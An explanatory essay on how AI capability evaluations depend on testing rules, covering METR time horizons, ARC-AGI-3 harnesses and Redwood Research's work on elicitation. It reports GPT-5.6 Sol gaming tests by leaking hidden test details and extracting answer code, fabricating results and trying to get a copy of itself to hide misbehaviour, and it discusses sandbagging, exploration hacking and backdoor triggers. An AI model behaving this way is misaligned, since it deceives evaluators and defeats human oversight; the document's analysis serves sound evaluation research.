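Budding acknowledges that even "tacit knowledge" may be the wrong term. A person normally needs some concept of France and of a capital to know the capital of France, but a structure that merely causes the right answers may not involve any concepts. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests a different limit. She argues that nobody can learn from descriptions alone what becoming a parent will be like for them. If she is right, combining everything a model has read about parenthood would produce more facts, but not that kind of knowledge.

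An evaluator has to say under what conditions the model succeeded, but doesn't have to settle which definition is right. A safety evaluator may want to know whether any likely user could get a fact out of the model, perhaps by combining two answers, while a company may want to know whether every customer could. "GPT-5 knows where Oasis first played" isn't specific enough for either purpose. The model might answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but be unable to say which band first played at the Boardwalk, or to use the answer to work out anything else. Failing the question about the Boardwalk therefore wouldn't show that the model lacked the fact.

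## Two frontier agents whose scores depend on the testing rules

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or the controls of a game. To test one, an evaluator chooses the software around the model and decides which ways of finishing a task count as success. In 2026, two OpenAI models each received widely different scores depending on these choices. GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on how the evaluators counted cheating, and GPT-6 Astra's depended on how much of its earlier thinking it could keep.

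### Measuring agents by the length of a task

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, rates agents by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and defines the 50 per cent time horizon as how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon might need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a skilled person four hours, but it would fail about half the tasks of that length.

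To estimate the horizon, METR finds out how long skilled people need for each of a large number of software tasks and records which ones the model completes. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, as *How to game the METR plot* explains. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

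The estimate is only reliable if the model fails enough of the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, so few tasks remained to measure the limit of its ability. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The human times are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks when it released Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of the measure.

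### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same simple harness (METR, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, June 2026). It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

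METR's estimate of Sol's horizon depended on what it did with these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest estimate is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities".

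Each rule makes an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Suppose a model makes 100 runs at long tasks and could complete the task honestly in 30 of them. Suppose also that every run with cheating would pass if the evaluator allowed it. The three rules then give these success rates:

| When the model cheats | Count as failure | Discard | Count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| In half of all runs, whether or not it could do the task | 15% | 30% | 65% |
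| In half of the runs where it couldn't do the task | 30% | 46% | 65% |
| In 20 of the runs where it could do the task | 10% | 12.5% | 30% |

The correct figure is always 30 per cent, and each rule gives it in only one row. Discarding the runs resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of dropping answers that weren't attempts at the task. It is neutral only if cheating has nothing to do with whether the model could have succeeded. An agent that tries a task honestly and looks for a loophole when it gets stuck will cheat mostly on tasks it can't do. Discarding those runs removes its failures and makes it look more capable.

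Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so it had to estimate the horizon from the model's results on other tasks. With *b* fixed at 1, a model that solves 90 per cent of four-hour tasks has an estimated horizon of 36 hours, and one that solves 95 per cent has an estimated horizon of 76 hours. A few lucky runs can therefore double the estimate, even though nobody has tested the model on tasks close to that length. This helps to explain why the interval for Sol reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

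Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, because an agent that steals the expected answer hasn't done the work. But it can understate ability, because a model that could do the task but took a shortcut is scored the same as one that couldn't. The resulting score isn't a safe lower limit on ability either, since any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

The obvious remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks. Clearer instructions might also help, because METR believes that task wording and the prompts in its harness affect how often models cheat. Until then, the 11.3-hour figure is the best guide to how Sol performs under METR's rules, but it is weak evidence of how much Sol could do if it always tried to do the task as intended.

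METR still had to judge the risk, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and it didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research.

### Longer tasks and real research

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report, the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical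 arguments.

Harder tasks should make it easier to find where a model starts to fail. Tasks that people grade have no hidden tests for the model to extract, although it might still learn to impress the graders. However, experts may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, whereas it is clear whether a program passes its tests.

Results from real work are lower than the time horizons might suggest. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that its coding agents' success on research tasks changed as follows between March and October:

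| Human time the task would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If we interpret these figures the way METR interprets its own, the agents' 50 per cent horizon in October was at most a few hours, well below even the lowest estimate for Sol. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in practice. He thinks this is partly because benchmark tasks tend to be tidy ones that a program can mark.

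The comparison supports him on practical usefulness, but it is weaker evidence about ability. An agent may fail a real task because nobody told it something that every employee knows, which would be a performance error. A single horizon also hides differences between types of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

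### GPT-6 Astra and its memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Scores depend partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so 60 per cent doesn't mean that it solved 60 per cent of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

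| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work.

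OpenAI had explained in July why this might matter. Its researchers were puzzled that Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the benchmark, so they looked at how it was playing. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

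Astra's improvement also depended on how much it reasoned. Switching harnesses added about 80 points at low effort, compared with 36 at maximum effort. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into notes, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI and ARC Prize emphasise different results. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that Astra saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize regards both scores as records. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the other harness to find out how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. It defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently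 as a person, and believes that such a system should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the Provider Adapter harness, with Sol's 7.8 per cent, from the Standard one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement over Sol.

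### Whose score it is

TNW argues that the 99.9 per cent score belongs to "an assembled system" and not to the model. That is true, but the 62.7 per cent score also came from a model with a harness, and a harness that deletes the model's reasoning isn't obviously closer to testing the model alone. Harding and Sharadin say that what counts as part of the model is largely a convention, so it is more useful to ask whether the harness behind the 99.9 per cent score supplied the ability to solve the games.

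The harness probably didn't supply much of the capability. ARC Prize describes nothing in it that explains how the games work. It preserves the model's earlier observations and reasoning, so a model that misunderstood a game would carry the error forward. Sol is a rough control because it was tested with similar settings but on a different set of games. It scored only 38.3 per cent, so those settings aren't enough for every capable model to succeed.

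People who played the games could also remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. Firestone's idea of a species-fair test therefore favours the second harness, since the first imposes a handicap the human players didn't have. ARC Prize has the reasonable reply that deciding what to write down is part of the intelligence it wants to measure. The 62.7 per cent is the better score for anyone who considers note-taking part of the ability, but the 99.9 per cent should get more weight if the only question is whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game.

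With other harnesses, it is harder to attribute the results to the model alone. ARC Prize also tried one called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human players had no such tools.

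Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. If that is right, Opus 5 might already have had the ability, or the harness might have supplied much of it. As with GPT-4's code tool, giving the same harness to a much weaker model would help to tell which.

The Standard harness gives researchers a like-for-like comparison of companies' models, though it may favour models that happen to perform well without their earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to a software developer choosing a model, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products and recommends both to its customers.

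### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

A safety evaluator needs to know the most a model is likely to do once people are using it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly things could go in a particular deployment. For example, a developer might want to limit the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model could insert into company code each month. The developer chooses a similar but safer task, tries to get the model to do it as well as possible, and uses the result to estimate the worst case in real use.

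Redwood distinguishes two purposes for elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation covers what people might get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. A red team stands in for those people, and the result is a safe upper limit if the red team is more capable than they are. Redwood thinks 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber and outperform the likely pool of lone terrorists, but they wouldn't outperform everyone who might work on a model whose weights are public.

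OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 shows how this kind of bound can fail. If the games had measured a dangerous skill, a red team using the official harness would have scored Sol at 13.3 per cent on the public set, while any customer who turned on two settings could have got 38.3 per cent from it. Redwood recommends repeating evaluations as scaffolds and training methods improve. Repeating them helps only if the developer controls access to the model and can respond to the new result.

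*Generalization-bounding* elicitation addresses a different danger, that the model itself behaves differently in use than in testing. A model might do badly on the test but well later because something in its real work brings out the skill. Even a skilled red team can't guarantee a safe limit on what the model can do, since the model may be holding back from them too. Redwood sets out separate conditions for relying on prompting and on fine-tuning.

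For prompting, the developer starts with a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing dangerous ones. The developer then has to:

- list the ways in which the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to cause harm, or imitating a person when it could do better;
- argue that the helpful-only training removed most of them;
- show that any that remain are unlikely.

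Training is likely to remove a habit that shows up on many tasks. Reluctance to cause harm should disappear if the training includes a few dangerous tasks. But a model that sandbags only on the most important tests might never do so in training, so training would not correct it.

Redwood thought that the models of the time could not sandbag so selectively, in which case prompting would be enough. That is harder to assume now, because METR found that Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Neither finding shows that Sol sandbagged, but developers can no longer argue that a model like Sol wouldn't think of sandbagging.

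Fine-tuning has to meet different conditions. If the model would sandbag on the test, it must also sandbag on the training tasks, training must penalise the poor performance, and the penalty must remove it. Redwood gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten and the split is random, there is a 50 per cent chance that this task is in the test half and the model was never trained on it.

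Making the two halves more alike reduces this risk, but the training may then teach the skill. Redwood thinks that even GPT-2, an early and weak model, could learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt.

The penalty can also fail because people can't penalise poor work they don't recognise as poor. Copying human solutions may make a model worse if the model works best in some other way. Redwood notes that agents on one research benchmark checked their score about eight times as often as people did. With reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying its best strategy, so training would never reward that strategy. Redwood calls this exploration hacking and suggests telling the model which strategy to try.

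Redwood considers experiments on models with a known hidden skill, such as password-locked models, the strongest evidence that elicitation works. But these models may not resemble one that learned to sandbag on its own, so an upper bound on capability from prompting or fine-tuning is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

### What the 2026 reports disclose

The published reports give some of the information that Redwood's argument requires. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. This access meets several of the conditions for prompting. The list doesn't include fine-tuning, so METR couldn't rely on the argument that depends on it. The summary also doesn't say how many people worked on the tests or for how many hours, which a reader would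 need to know to compare the testers with likely attackers.

METR (2026) gives more detail about its effort to test Claude Opus 5.5. It had access to the model through Anthropic's API for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and says it wasn't meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A low score on such a short test would be weak evidence that a longer search would also fail.

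METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes other checks for deliberate underperformance. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Redwood's third condition for prompting calls for this kind of evidence, although it depends on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing.

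Developers disclose some problems themselves, but they sometimes give little detail about their tests. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its safety report for GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW found that OpenAI's report on Astra gave almost no information about one internal test of false answers, not even the number of questions.

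METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the most extensive access but the least public evidence. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using confidential information as well as public results. This access can let assessors answer questions that no benchmark can, such as whether agents' successes lead to faster progress. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.
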